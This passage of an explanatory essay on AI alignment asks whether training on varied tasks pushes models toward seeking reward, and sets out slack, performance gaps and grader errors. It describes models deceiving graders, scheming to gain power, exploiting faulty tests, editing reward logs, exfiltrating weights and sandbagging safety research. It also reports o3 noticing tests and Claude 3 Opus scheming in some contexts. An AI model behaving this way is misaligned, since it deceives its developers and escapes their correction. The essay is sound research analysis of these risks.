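# How much room varied training leaves for motives other than minimizing loss

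## What slack in training means

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, repeatedly scores the model's outputs, and shifts the weights toward values that would have scored better. The resulting model scores well, but researchers in AI safety disagree about what it aims at, if it aims at anything. Some expect that training on enough different kinds of task will produce a model that aims at the score itself. Others think that training leaves room, called "slack", for many other aims.

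### How training changes a model

Large language models go through two main stages of training. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For text, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

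loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

A model that gave the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) The training software then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

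Reinforcement learning usually comes later, in post-training. The model produces a whole answer, a program or a series of actions, and a grader gives the result a number, the reward. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, outputs that people prefer earn more; with "verifiable rewards", the model works on problems in mathematics or programming where software can check the answer. The simplest algorithms change the weights like this:

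change in weights ∝ reward × (the direction that makes this output more likely)

Most practical versions first subtract the typical reward for the task, so that better-than-usual outputs become more likely and worse-than-usual ones less so.

The term "training signal" means the number that training pushes down, if it is a loss, or up, if it is a reward. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models will fake good behavior to gain power, uses "reward" in a similarly broad sense, for whatever feedback drives the updates.

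Neither formula has a term for why the network produced its output. Two networks that write the same program get the same reward even if they work differently inside, so a model can do well for reasons its developers never intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of learning the signs of the disease. A network's internal workings still affect how the next update changes it, because the update adjusts the weights that produced the output.

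### Motives and signal-seekers

In this debate, a motive is whatever in a model favors actions it expects to lead to some result, X. The definition follows *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), which calls such a motive an "X-seeker". X can be as ambitious as long-run power or as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. Attributing a motive to a model describes how it behaves, and makes no claim about feelings or about a distinct part of the network that corresponds to the motive. The definition can fit any behavior, because any model can be described as a bundle of seekers, each of which favors exactly the action the model takes in that context. So a motive is worth naming only if it helps predict what the model will do in new situations. It often does, because motives that produce identical behavior in training can lead to radically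 different outcomes once the model is in use, as a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), points out.

A signal-seeker is a model that represents the training signal and chooses its outputs in order to score well on it. It is called a reward-seeker if the signal is reward and a loss-seeker if the signal is loss. A model can score well without being a signal-seeker. *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay built around a mathematical toy model, describes the extreme case of a network that has memorized a good action for every training environment, and so earns full reward without any concept of reward. Højmark and colleagues likewise count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. On their account, the degree can vary by setting, so the same model might reason about graders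 when it writes code but rely on ordinary habits of helpfulness in chat.

A model cannot aim at a signal it knows nothing about, so signal-seeking requires some situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is in training and of how that training works. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra (2022) places this awareness on a spectrum. Computer-controlled video game characters have none. OpenAI's early model GPT-3 could state, given the right prompt, that OpenAI had trained it, but it could not reliably use that knowledge to predict text about its own design. A law-firm associate has far more awareness than either, and knows well that how much they drink at happy hours after work will affect whether they make partner. Cotra expects very capable models to understand their own position at least that well.

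Training itself may supply the knowledge. In a talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra argues that a model that understands its own training well can better predict what it will see, so pressure to lower the loss also pushes it toward awareness. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) followed the company's o3 model through part of its capabilities training, which contained no alignment tasks. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of samples in which o3 remarked that it was facing such a test still rose from 2% to 20.6%.

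### The argument from variety

Cotra imagines a company that first trains a model on prediction and then applies reinforcement learning to a wide mix of work. Mathematics puzzles earn reward for speed and correctness. Games earn it for winning, and answers to factual questions earn it when a human evaluator believes they are true. The argument about such training runs as follows:

1. Varied training tasks reward different things.
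2. Only a model that aims at the training signal itself does best on all of them.
3. Training favors whatever does best.
4. So varied training pushes a model toward aiming at the signal.

*Physics of RL* puts the conclusion forward as a hypothesis for experiments to check: more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The first step is fairly safe if task variety means the number of different situations and scoring rules in training. Ten thousand programming problems that are all scored by automatic tests offer many situations but perhaps only one scoring rule, and a model might need only one motive to do well on all of them.

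The second and third steps fit together less neatly than they seem to. Step 2 is a claim about ranking: the signal-seeker comes first. Step 3 is a claim about what training does with a ranking, and there the margin matters as well as the order. That margin is the performance gap, the difference in average score between two motives on the tasks actually used in training. For two equally capable models, one with motive A and one with motive B,

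performance gap = Σ (share of training that task *i* makes up) × (A's score on *i* − B's score on *i*)

Because the gap is an average over all of training, a motive that leads to poor scores on rare tasks can still lose very little overall. Two motives are in an exact tie if they lead to equally scored behavior on every training task, and in a near tie if the gap between them is small but not zero. An exact tie between the signal-seeker and some other model would make step 2 false. If there is only a near tie, step 2 is still true, but the conclusion depends on whether training responds to such a small gap.

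### Carlsmith's account of slack

Carlsmith (2023), in *On "slack" in training*, a section of the *Scheming AIs* report, introduced the term to discuss how sensitive training is to small differences in reward. Several of the report's arguments depend on this sensitivity, because the differences in reward they rely on between kinds of model may be quite small. When slack is low, training pushes the model strongly toward the highest reward it can get, so the fact that a kind of model would earn less than it could is a strong reason to think training will not produce it. When slack is high, this is only a weak reason, because training could still produce models that earn less than the maximum. High slack therefore also makes it less certain which model will emerge.

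Carlsmith illustrates slack by comparing two firms. An intense financial firm with little slack immediately fires anyone who falls behind in generating profits, so the remaining employees are presumably fixated on profit, or perhaps on the profits their supervisors think they are generating. At a firm with more slack, people drink martinis at lunch and pursue projects only vaguely connected to the business, and they keep their jobs as long as they bring in some money some of the time. Similarly, if a model trained to help with science has instead learned a general curiosity, it will sometimes pursue interesting questions that don't help the scientists. Training with little slack would probably not leave the model with that motive, but training with plenty of slack might.

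The brain's reward system and evolution are looser parallels to AI training. Many people could get more reward if they pursued pleasure more directly, and humans have far fewer descendants than they could. Both cases show that a process can select for something over a long time without producing creatures that pursue it. Neither can be used to estimate how much slack AI training leaves, and Carlsmith allows that much longer selection might produce creatures that pursue their genetic fitness far more actively.

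Carlsmith admits to having no good way of making the idea of slack much more precise and allows that it may turn out to mislead. We can still define slack as how far a model can fall short of the best score it could reach and still come out of training unchanged. It then has the same units as the performance gap, so the two can be compared. This definition is hard to apply because the update rules above contain no cutoff below which a gap leaves the model unchanged. In principle, even a tiny gap produces a tiny push on the weights. Whether that push has a meaningful effect depends on how long training continues, how noisy the scores are and what else is moving the same weights. Slack therefore depends on the particular training run and can differ between stages of the same run. Carlsmith thinks developers could plausibly reduce it by training longer and on more data, guesses that pre-training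 has less of it than later reinforcement learning, and leans toward wanting less.

### Pressure and variety

Harder training may not settle what a model is aiming at. In an example from Carlsmith, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects in any training environment. A model that wants gold coins and a model that wants gold things of any sort will then behave identically and earn identical reward, so low slack would not separate them. It would remove models that earn less reward, such as one that sometimes chases red things or one that wastes time before going for the coin.

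Turner (2022) had already made this point with a different color in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red objects. Something similar happened with a game-playing agent that Højmark and colleagues cite. The agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned it reward. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of its training levels.

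A new situation can separate the two gold-seekers. Carlsmith suggests an environment where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins, but only coins are rewarded. Suppose one training scene in a hundred is like this, a coin is worth one point, and the model that wants gold things always takes the cupcake and misses the coin. Its performance gap is then 0.01 points per scene. The two models no longer tie exactly, so training pressure now matters. Training will correct the model that wants gold things only if the slack is less than 0.01 points per scene.

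| | Coins are the only gold objects | One scene in a hundred has an easier gold cupcake |
|---|---|---|
| **High slack** | "Get coins", "get gold things" and some models that collect fewer coins can all survive | The same models can survive, though "get gold things" now scores slightly lower |
| **Low slack** | "Get coins" and "get gold things" both survive | "Get coins" survives and "get gold things" does not |

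The table leaves out a model whose goal is reward and which collects coins because they earn it. That model would survive in all four cells. Carlsmith's term "max reward goal target" covers any goal that tracks reward very closely on the inputs the model meets in training. Coins, gold things and the reward process itself all qualify, though gold things stop qualifying once the cupcakes appear. More variety can keep eliminating narrow goals like "get gold things", but it doesn't eliminate a competent reward-seeker, which adjusts to whatever the new scene rewards. Højmark and colleagues conclude that adding situations, the standard fix for a model that has learned the wrong goal, may fail here because an aligned model and a reward-seeker can behave identically throughout training.

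Researchers draw three different conclusions about where training on many tasks leads. The first is that enough variety weakens narrower motives and pushes models toward aiming at the training signal. Cotra's scenario and *Physics of RL* support this view. The second is that many motives score equally well or almost as well on everything in training, so their scores do not distinguish them. Mallen and Shlegeris supply much of the material for this view. The third, which Turner defends and Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates, is that the outcome depends on the model's initial tendencies and its history of learning, because reward can strengthen only what the model already tries.

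## The case that varied training favors a model aimed at the signal

Suppose a model in training aims at something other than reward, such as following its developers' written rules. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to the *AI 2027* scenario of near-future AI development, argues that in some training situations this model will score lower than it would if it cared only about reward. Each time that happens, the update shifts the model a little toward caring about reward. The argument is about smart models that know a good deal about their own training, for which trying to score well is the best way to do so.

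People who take this argument seriously can still doubt its conclusion. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that reward would feature prominently among the goals of Agent-3, an advanced model in the scenario, and two colleagues gave 5% and 20%. The strength of the argument depends largely on how often a model with other aims would lose reward. The most detailed reason to expect such losses is that graders make mistakes.

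### Graders' mistakes

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, compares two strategies a model could follow in varied training. One is to be straightforwardly honest and obedient. The other, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", is to make its behavior look as good as possible to the graders and knowingly go against their wishes whenever that earns more reward. The two strategies lead to the same output on many tasks, but to different outputs where a grader makes a mistake that the model can foresee.

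Some of these mistakes are false beliefs. A model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have earned more reward by hiding evidence that the Earth goes around the Sun. Graders also respond to presentation, much as customers tip a charming barista more, so a model can gain by seeming hardworking, kind or politically agreeable. People also tend to underweight harms that are rare, delayed or spread thinly over many victims. In one of Cotra's examples, a model could make a company's supply chain more efficient from day to day, which people notice, while leaving it less able to cope with rare but costly shortages.

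Each mistake of this kind pushes the model away from honesty. The resulting performance gap depends on how common such mistakes are and how much a model gains by exploiting them.

Developers can try to remove the mistakes. They might hire more thoughtful graders, ask the model to justify its choices, or build artificial situations that tempt it to misbehave and penalize it when it does. Cotra expects these measures to eliminate bad behavior that people can recognize and test for. The highest-scoring strategy would then change, but Cotra doubts it would become honesty, because the model would still gain by exploiting the better graders' remaining biases and by working out which temptations are artificial. Honesty can score as well as playing the training game only if training contains no situation in which the model could realize that dishonesty would score higher.

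This supports step 2 of the argument from variety, that only a signal-seeker does best on every task, but only against one rival, the honest model. A signal-seeker strictly outscores an honest model as long as some exploitable mistakes remain. But Cotra grants that a model could keep a benevolent goal throughout training if it chose to act exactly as a reward-maximizer would, and that many other goals could produce the same behavior. If developers removed every exploitable mistake, an honest model would also match the signal-seeker's score. Cotra suspects that the training game would still be the more likely result, but doesn't argue for this.

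Cotra also defends step 3, the claim that training favors whatever does best. Some had suggested that honesty might be such a simple or natural strategy that training would settle on it even if it earned slightly less reward. Cotra calls it brittle to bet on this, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a model that can transform science but too weak to move that model off a strategy that "predictably and consistently" earns less. This reply is fair if exploitable mistakes are common, but if they turn up once in a million tasks, honesty still earns less on average, though hardly consistently. Kokotajlo lists this among the reasons for doubt, since training has a finite number of steps and conflicts between honesty and reward may be too rare to matter within them.

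Losing reward for honesty also doesn't necessarily teach a model to care about reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a model that wants to do what its developers intend. One of its coding tasks has a faulty test, and the model loses reward because it won't write in the wrong answer that the test expects. Training might make the model care less about its developers' intentions, or it might leave that motive alone and lead the model to believe that its developers wanted the wrong answer written in. Either change would fix the score, but the two resulting models would behave differently if the developers later convinced them that writing in such answers was unwanted.

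### Inventing methods for new tasks

Cotra's argument depends on graders making mistakes. Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives an argument that could apply even if the grading were perfect. A wrapper-mind is a mind with a single fixed goal that all its other abilities serve. Ruthenis argues that training in diverse enough environments moves a model toward being a wrapper-mind whose goal is the scoring rule.

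Ruthenis concedes that working out what would score best is slow, and that quick habits suited to a familiar environment often do just as well. A calculator, for example, gets its sums right without having goals. But suppose training keeps moving the model between very different environments, including some new ones. A collection of habits amounts to pursuing some stand-in for the score, and with enough variety, pursuing the stand-in will fail to get the best score in at least one environment. It then seems almost tautological to Ruthenis that the only way to keep the model aimed at the score is to aim it there explicitly.

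A commenter on the post thought its argument was too close to a tautology, because Ruthenis could answer any example of training that produced a model with other aims by saying the environments had not been diverse enough. The commenter also pointed out that a smart model could care about something merely correlated with reward, work out what training rewarded, and score just as well as a model that cared about reward. Each additional scenario might improve the model's knowledge of the scoring rule without changing its goals.

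Ruthenis responded with a different version of the argument, which relies on the model's limited memory:

1. In varied enough training, the habits needed for every environment won't all fit in the model.
2. So the model needs some internal process that invents new methods as it goes.
3. That process has to aim at something, because a method is only good or bad relative to a purpose.
4. If it aims at anything other than what training rewards, the model spends time and resources on things that earn nothing, and training can improve the score by re-aiming it.

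The fourth step is strongest when resources are scarce. In some environments a model will have barely enough to succeed, and using any of it on another goal may make it fail the task. Ruthenis expects training to remove such goals, with updates proportional to how distracting they are. Kokotajlo gives an example of how this could happen to a goal that developers wanted. A model that takes seriously an instruction to act in humanity's best interests might stop now and then to check whether its work serves those interests, which would leave it less time for the task.

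The commenter accepted that a capable model would need to invent new methods, but not that the model had to use this ability to serve the scoring rule. People can plan for almost any purpose, even though evolution shaped that ability through its effects on survival and reproduction. A model might likewise use a general problem-solving ability to pursue whatever goals it already had.

### The boat that does donuts

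The two then argued about whether training would remove an aim that did not improve the model's performance in training. The commenter thought an influence picked up early in training could persist, because it is a circuit in the network and keeps affecting the model's behavior unless something disconnects or overwrites it.

Ruthenis answered with an example based on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a well-known trained agent went around in circles hitting targets for points. In Ruthenis's version, the boat earns reward for winning the race, but it has somehow learned to do a "donut", a tight loop, before heading for the finish. When it wins, training reinforces everything it did, including the donut. But the donuts vary, and the boat finishes sooner after a small one. Training therefore reinforces small donuts more strongly, and they shrink until the boat stops doing them. A preference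 for artful donuts would not make the boat better at them either, because training would reinforce good and bad donuts equally. Only its racing would improve from one race to the next.

The commenter agreed that in theory a tendency that training doesn't reward would fade as training approached its end point, but replied that real training never reaches that point. The commenter added that the boat might also get better at donuts by practicing within a single race, without any change to its weights. Ruthenis treated this as the crux. If models can quickly learn to improve within a single episode at things that training doesn't reward, there is no strong pressure on what their problem-solving ability aims at, and Ruthenis would have to rethink the whole position.

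The example also depends on how the race is scored. Small donuts have an advantage only if finishing faster earns more reward or makes a win more likely. If every win earned one point and the boat was fast enough to win anyway, the donut wouldn't lower its score. Always passing a buoy on the left wouldn't lower it either, if passing on the right is just as quick. Training can remove an aim that uses up something the score depends on, such as time, fuel or attention. If an aim uses up nothing like that, the score is exactly the same with or without it, and Ruthenis gives no reason for the aim to disappear.

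Ruthenis's conclusion is also weaker than it first appears. Ruthenis explained later in the exchange that the model would come to aim at the natural goal behind the scoring rule, such as winning the race, and wouldn't necessarily care about reward as such. The exception is a scoring rule with no natural goal behind it, such as one that rewards winning in some races and punishes it in others, depending on random features of the scene. In that case, the shortest description of what earns reward is the rule itself.

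That affects how we should read step 1, that varied tasks reward different things. Training on a thousand kinds of race would teach a model to win races. It would learn to aim at the training signal only if the tasks' scoring rules had nothing simpler in common than producing a score. Even then, a model might infer a goal from each new task instead. One commenter in the thread asked why a network would need to represent the reward function at all if it could generate "win this game of Go" directly from the context. Such a model wouldn't be aiming at the signal, but it would score just as well whenever the goal it inferred was the one that earned reward.

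Ruthenis's argument supports step 2 against models with a fixed set of habits, because such models will fail somewhere if training is varied enough. It also supports step 3 where a stray aim lowers the model's score. By this argument, a signal-seeker is one of the best scorers, along with models that set themselves the right goal for each task.

### How often training reinforces a general motive

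Cotra and Ruthenis mostly compare how well different models would score. Mallen and Shlegeris add an argument about how motives gain influence during training. Suppose a model has picked up narrow motives, each suited to an environment it has already met. When it enters a new environment, none of these motives fits, but the model knows enough about the world to tell which actions would earn more reward. A general motive such as reward-seeking lets the model use that knowledge immediately. The resulting actions earn more reward, so the update strengthens the general motive. The same thing happens in the next new environment.

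If a model trains in 1,000 environments and makes 100 attempts in each, a motive that is useful in only one environment can be reinforced at most 100 times, while a motive that is useful in all of them can be reinforced up to 100,000 times.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with how language models learn to predict text. Training on a passage makes a model more likely to reproduce that passage, and it also strengthens general patterns that would have helped predict it. The passage may never come up again, but the general patterns apply to many other passages, so they receive more updates overall and make up much of what the model learns. Larger models learn more general patterns.

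One weakness in the comparison is that larger models may also memorize a growing proportion of the documents they train on, according to research cited by a commenter on the essay. If so, general patterns can grow stronger without driving out narrow ones, and the same might be true of motives. Narrow motives also have advantages, because a habit suited to a particular context is faster than reasoning from a general goal and often more reliable. A reward-seeker can use such habits too, but it needs to know when to override them.

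A general motive also keeps its advantage only while new environments keep arriving. Once a narrow motive earns full reward in some environment, all the model's outputs there score about the same, so an update rule that compares each output with the typical reward for the task reinforces none of them. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that training will include too few kinds of incentive for general motives to win out. Developers might use only a handful of reward functions, such as a set of tests and a fixed reward model (a model that grades outputs). A model with one narrow motive for each reward function could then earn the maximum reward. The number of reward functions may therefore matter more than the number of tasks. The toy model in *Physics of RL* addresses this kind of question.

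This argument mainly supports step 3, by explaining how training could strengthen a general motive even when a bundle of narrow ones would eventually have scored just as well. It gives little support to the word "only" in step 2. It also doesn't favor reward-seeking in particular, because Mallen and Shlegeris expect the same process to strengthen scheming, in which a model scores well in order to gain power later.

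### When signal-seeking scores strictly best

It is fairly easy to show that a signal-seeker is one of the best scorers. It can produce any output that another model with the same abilities would, and it will do so if it expects that output to score highest. As long as its expectations about scoring are accurate and forming them doesn't hurt its performance, no such model can beat it on average. Showing that it is the *only* best scorer requires showing that every other such model scores lower somewhere in training.

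An honest model loses only if graders make mistakes worth exploiting. Suppose that a dishonest answer earns an extra *g* points if the grader is fooled and loses *c* points if the grader notices, and that the chance of fooling the grader is *q*. Dishonesty pays on average when

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

If fooling the grader earns an extra 0.5 points and getting caught loses 2, dishonesty raises the expected score only when its chance of success is above 80%. Training may contain no such situations. Kokotajlo allows that grading might become accurate enough that following the written rules never conflicts with earning reward, at least on the training tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that developers can also remove the conflict by changing the training instructions to match what actually earns reward. If the instructions for a programming task are to pass the tests by any means, an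 obedient model can exploit a faulty test as freely as a reward-seeker can.

A model that runs on habits does worse than one aimed at the signal only if it meets tasks its habits don't cover. If the same tasks keep coming back, it can learn a good response to each one and do just as well. Sometimes a single habit is enough. Kokotajlo gives the example of a video game in which moving up and to the right always earns reward. That habit could be easier for a model to learn than the idea of reward.

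The signal-seeker has to be able to infer what is being scored. In the example with an 80% threshold, a model that can't distinguish a 90% chance of fooling the grader from a 50% chance may do better to stay honest. A model that overestimates its chances will score worse than an honest one. Very capable models may well understand their own training, as Cotra expects, and human feedback would show them what graders like and what they overlook. But predicting how a particular grader will mark a particular answer requires much more than this general knowledge. It also takes effort, which puts the signal-seeker at a disadvantage if training penalizes long reasoning or limits the time for each task.

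These conditions are harder to meet together than separately. If the instructions for a new task state the real scoring rule, a model that follows instructions does as well as one that seeks reward. If the real rule is different and the model can't discover it, seeking reward doesn't help. The reward-seeking model therefore outscores honest models and models that run on habit only on tasks where the real scoring rule differs from the apparent one and the model can tell. Even then, it doesn't outscore a competent schemer, which has the same reason to work out the real rule and can give the same answer.

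## The case that equally good and nearly as good motives survive

Several kinds of model, including a competent schemer, can match a signal-seeker's score. This supports the exact-tie reply to the argument from variety. If several motives lead to the top score, a process that favors top scorers doesn't favor any one of them. According to the near-tie reply, a motive that scores slightly below the top can also survive, even if a signal-seeker scores strictly best.

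The two replies fail under different conditions. An exact tie between two motives persists however long training continues on the same tasks, and ends as soon as training includes a task on which they score differently. In a near tie, the motives already score differently, so training can start to favor the better-scoring one without any new task if it runs longer or with less noise.

### Goals that earn the maximum

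Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, calls a goal "max-reward" if pursuing it in training leads to roughly the maximum reward that the model's other abilities allow. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps.) Whether a goal is max-reward therefore depends on the model as well as on the training data. Winning can be a max-reward goal for a weak chess program even if the program loses most of its games. Because the definition says "roughly", it also includes goals that lead to very slightly less than the maximum reward.

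Carlsmith uses evolution to suggest how different such goals can be. If human technology stayed at its present level and natural selection continued for vastly longer, the people who came to dominate might value spreading their genes for its own sake. They might instead just want as many children as possible, or they might raise large families to gain power for their values later. All of these motives could lead to about the same number of descendants, and Carlsmith has no firm view about which would win. In AI training, the corresponding goals are the reward itself (or whatever the developers meant to reward), a close stand-in for it, and later power.

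### Three families of top scorers

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sorts such motives with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect both numbers, and the reward determines which motives training strengthens and so which influence the agent once developers deploy it. That influence has further effects, such as long-term power. A motive does well to the extent that the actions it favors give it influence in deployment.

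We can often judge a motive from its place on the graph without working out every action it would lead to, but sometimes the result depends on what the model is able to do. For example, a model might want a high number in the log file where the software records rewards. If its best option is to write better programs, this raises both the actual reward and the recorded number, so the model scores as well as a reward-seeker. If it finds a way to edit the log directly, it can raise the recorded number without raising the reward used in training, and it then scores worse than a reward-seeker.

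Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motives that do as well as possible under this graph. Fitness-seekers aim at reward or at selection. Reward is the only route to influence in the simple graph, so a model that maximizes reward has also done everything it can to be selected. An influence-seeker, which wants to keep influencing the model's behavior, would act the same way in ordinary training. Developers could separate the two with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the model high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker accepts, while the influence-seeker declines because it expects developers to train away the tendency to accept such offers before they deploy the model. Once developers use tests like this to decide what to release, a pure reward-seeker no longer does best, even though its training score is still perfect.

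A schemer tries to be selected because selection would help it get something else it wants. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future needs power, and to get it the model must first come through training with its goal intact, so it gets as much reward as it can. Carlsmith stresses that a very wide range of goals would lead to this behavior, provided that scheming is a good way to gain power. But a schemer has to work out that its goal calls for good scores and keep checking whether the time has come to defect, and this extra reasoning may reduce its reward. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a schemer may give up some of its chance of being selected to pursue its goal in another way, such as copying its weights to an outside computer or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. It may also mistake a trap for a real opportunity to defect, and training would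 then penalize it.

Kludges, the third family, combine narrow motives that together score well. The coding agent might want to pass correct tests, pass faulty ones and get a high score from the reward model. The first motive alone wouldn't be enough, because faulty tests and the reward model also contribute to the reward. The motives also need the right relative strengths. Suppose a change to the program would gain 1 point from the tests and lose 0.5 from the reward model. The change would raise the total by 0.5, but an agent that cares three times too much about the reward model's score would count the loss as 1.5 and leave the program alone.

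Such conflicts matter less if each motive is active in only a few places. Some motives are sparse, meaning the model always has them but rarely gets a chance to act on them. For example, wanting to pass faulty tests makes no difference where every test is correct. Other motives are context-dependent, meaning the model has them only in certain settings. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, studied by Anthropic researchers, that cared about exploiting flaws in the grading when it wrote code but behaved as intended in chat. A narrow motive has to be compatible with high reward only where it is active, so many motives can serve as parts of a kludge, including simple rules such as never exploiting the tests when a certain warning is present.

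The families can overlap, since scheming can depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris report that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes, but does so for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. The list is also incomplete. A model might pursue an internal signal that training has tied to success, much as people pursue happiness, and score as well as a reward-seeker without seeking reward.

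### Reward for an episode or for an action

Even the term "reward-seeker" covers motives that training may be unable to tell apart. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay that the AI safety organization published in January 2026, compares two of them. An episode is a set of actions that share a reward, such as all the steps a model takes to fix a bug. One kind of reward-seeker wants the whole episode to score well. Another cares only about how strongly training will reinforce the action it is taking now. In basic reinforcement learning, that depends on the action's return, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

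*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of the episode. With no discounting (γ = 1), each step of a three-step episode with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 has a return of 1, the same as the reward for the whole episode. The model motivated by reward for the episode therefore behaves identically to the one motivated by return on its current action, however long training lasts.

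The tie can break if training rewards individual steps. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the model can have 1 point now or 1.05 points at the next step. Waiting gives the higher total for the episode, but taking the point now gives the higher discounted return, 1 against 0.945. An algorithm that reinforces actions by their discounted return would favor taking the point now. Redwood Research also points to subtler causes, such as algorithms that limit the size of the update for each action separately.

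The difference could matter for safety. A model that cares only about its current action might be less dangerous, because taking over the world with a single action would be nearly impossible. According to the essay, this offers little reassurance, because a model's successive actions might still cooperate for mutual benefit.

Adding new scenes, as with the gold cupcakes, can't separate a reward-seeker from a schemer, because both will do whatever earns reward in the new scene. Process-based supervision, in which graders judge how a model works instead of what it achieves, has the same limitation. It makes wanting certain outcomes less useful for earning reward, but it doesn't put a schemer at a disadvantage, because a schemer will work in whatever way the graders like.

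### Models that want what their developers want

A model that wants to do what its developers intend scores as well in training as a reward-seeker if the grader makes no exploitable mistakes. Random grading errors don't give the reward-seeker an advantage, because it can't predict them either.

Mallen and Shlegeris think exploitable mistakes are already hard to avoid and will get harder as companies train models on more difficult tasks. Redwood Research still sees one reason to doubt that fitness-seekers will emerge. Inoculation prompting, which rewrites the training instructions to match what earns reward, can let models with aligned motives earn close to the maximum reward.

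Developers can also design a reward to track an outcome they can't measure directly. A company might want an agent to speed up AI research over many years, and reward it for what graders judge to be progress. If the graders judge well, an agent that wants research to advance will score well, even though advancing research doesn't cause its reward or result from the agent being selected.

An aligned model could score as well as a reward-maximizer even where the grader is wrong, if it acts just as a reward-maximizer would. Cotra grants that this is possible. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that, in theory, it might act this way because a model that wants its behavior in deployment to be good for people must first be selected in training, just as a schemer must be before it can gain power.

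### A grader that is wrong on 2% of tasks

An honest model that won't play along with a grader's predictable errors is in a near tie at best. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a grader makes such errors on 2% of training tasks, and that on each of those the honest model earns 0.3 less than a reward-seeker. The performance gap is

0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006

If the reward-seeker scores 0.9 on every task, and the honest model scores 0.9 on all but the misgraded ones, the honest model averages 0.894, which is less than 1% below the reward-seeker's average.

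The loss isn't spread evenly, however. On 98 tasks in 100 the two models earn the same score, so those tasks don't push the model away from honesty. On the other two, which are misgraded, the honest model gets only 0.6 out of a possible 0.9. If it ever tries the answer that the grader rewards, training will reinforce that answer over the honest one. All the pressure away from honesty comes from these two tasks, where the gap is 0.3, though it averages only 0.006 across all 100. The strength of training's response to either gap depends on the noise in the scores and the number of attempts.

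The model may therefore learn something specific to those tasks. Suppose all the errors come from programming tasks with a certain kind of faulty test. The model could learn to return whatever such a test expects and stay honest everywhere else:

| | Accurately graded tasks (98%) | Misgraded tasks (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest model** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.894 |
| **Honest model with an exception for faulty tests** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
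| **Reward-seeker** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the exception added, the model is a kludge in which honesty is by far the largest part. The near tie is now an exact tie, so errors of this kind no longer push training to change the main motive.

Mallen and Shlegeris make the related suggestion that less influential, unintended motives could "fill in the suboptimal cracks" left by the ones developers wanted. Cotra's account leaves room for the same outcome. Cotra argues that if a benevolent goal lowered the model's reward, training would keep pushing the model away from having that goal, or at least from acting on it. A model that learns an exception can keep the goal but not act on it in one kind of case. That model isn't quite what its developers wanted, because it may also return wrong answers in deployment when a task looks like the ones with faulty tests.

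### When exceptions add up

A single exception may be easy to learn, but real graders make many kinds of error, and each kind requires its own exception. The advantage that Mallen and Shlegeris see in general motives then applies to errors too. Suppose the grader misjudges 20,000 of a million attempts. If all the errors are of one kind, the model has 20,000 chances to learn one exception. If there are 500 equally common kinds, it has only 40 chances to learn each exception, while a general motive to give graders what they want would help on all 20,000.

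A higher error rate also widens the gap. If the grader errs on 20% of tasks and the loss on each of those tasks stays at 0.3, an honest model without exceptions falls short by 0.06 on average. A model with exceptions for all of those errors would act on its exceptions in a fifth of tasks, and it would be hard to call honesty its main motive in any setting where the exceptions were common.

Even so, a long list of exceptions would become a new main motive only if the errors had something in common that the model could detect in advance.

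What the model learns from one error would also have to carry over to other errors, and to tasks that the grader judges correctly. This kind of transfer is central to *Physics of RL*. In its toy model, a network can eventually earn full reward in every environment with or without reasoning about reward. Reward-seeking can still take over before then if it starts with better scores or improves faster. Each time the network reasons about reward successfully in one environment, it becomes somewhat more likely to do so in similar ones, and with enough environments these boosts add up. If learning to satisfy faulty tests made a model no more likely to flatter a human grader, 500 exceptions could remain separate. The essay doesn't measure how much transfer there is in real training, but it proposes experiments that would.

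Finally, thinking about the grader has to be cheap, because on most tasks it gains nothing. Suppose that checking for errors costs a reward-seeker *k* points on every task, perhaps because training penalizes long reasoning. It then outscores a plain honest model only if

error rate × 0.3 > *k*

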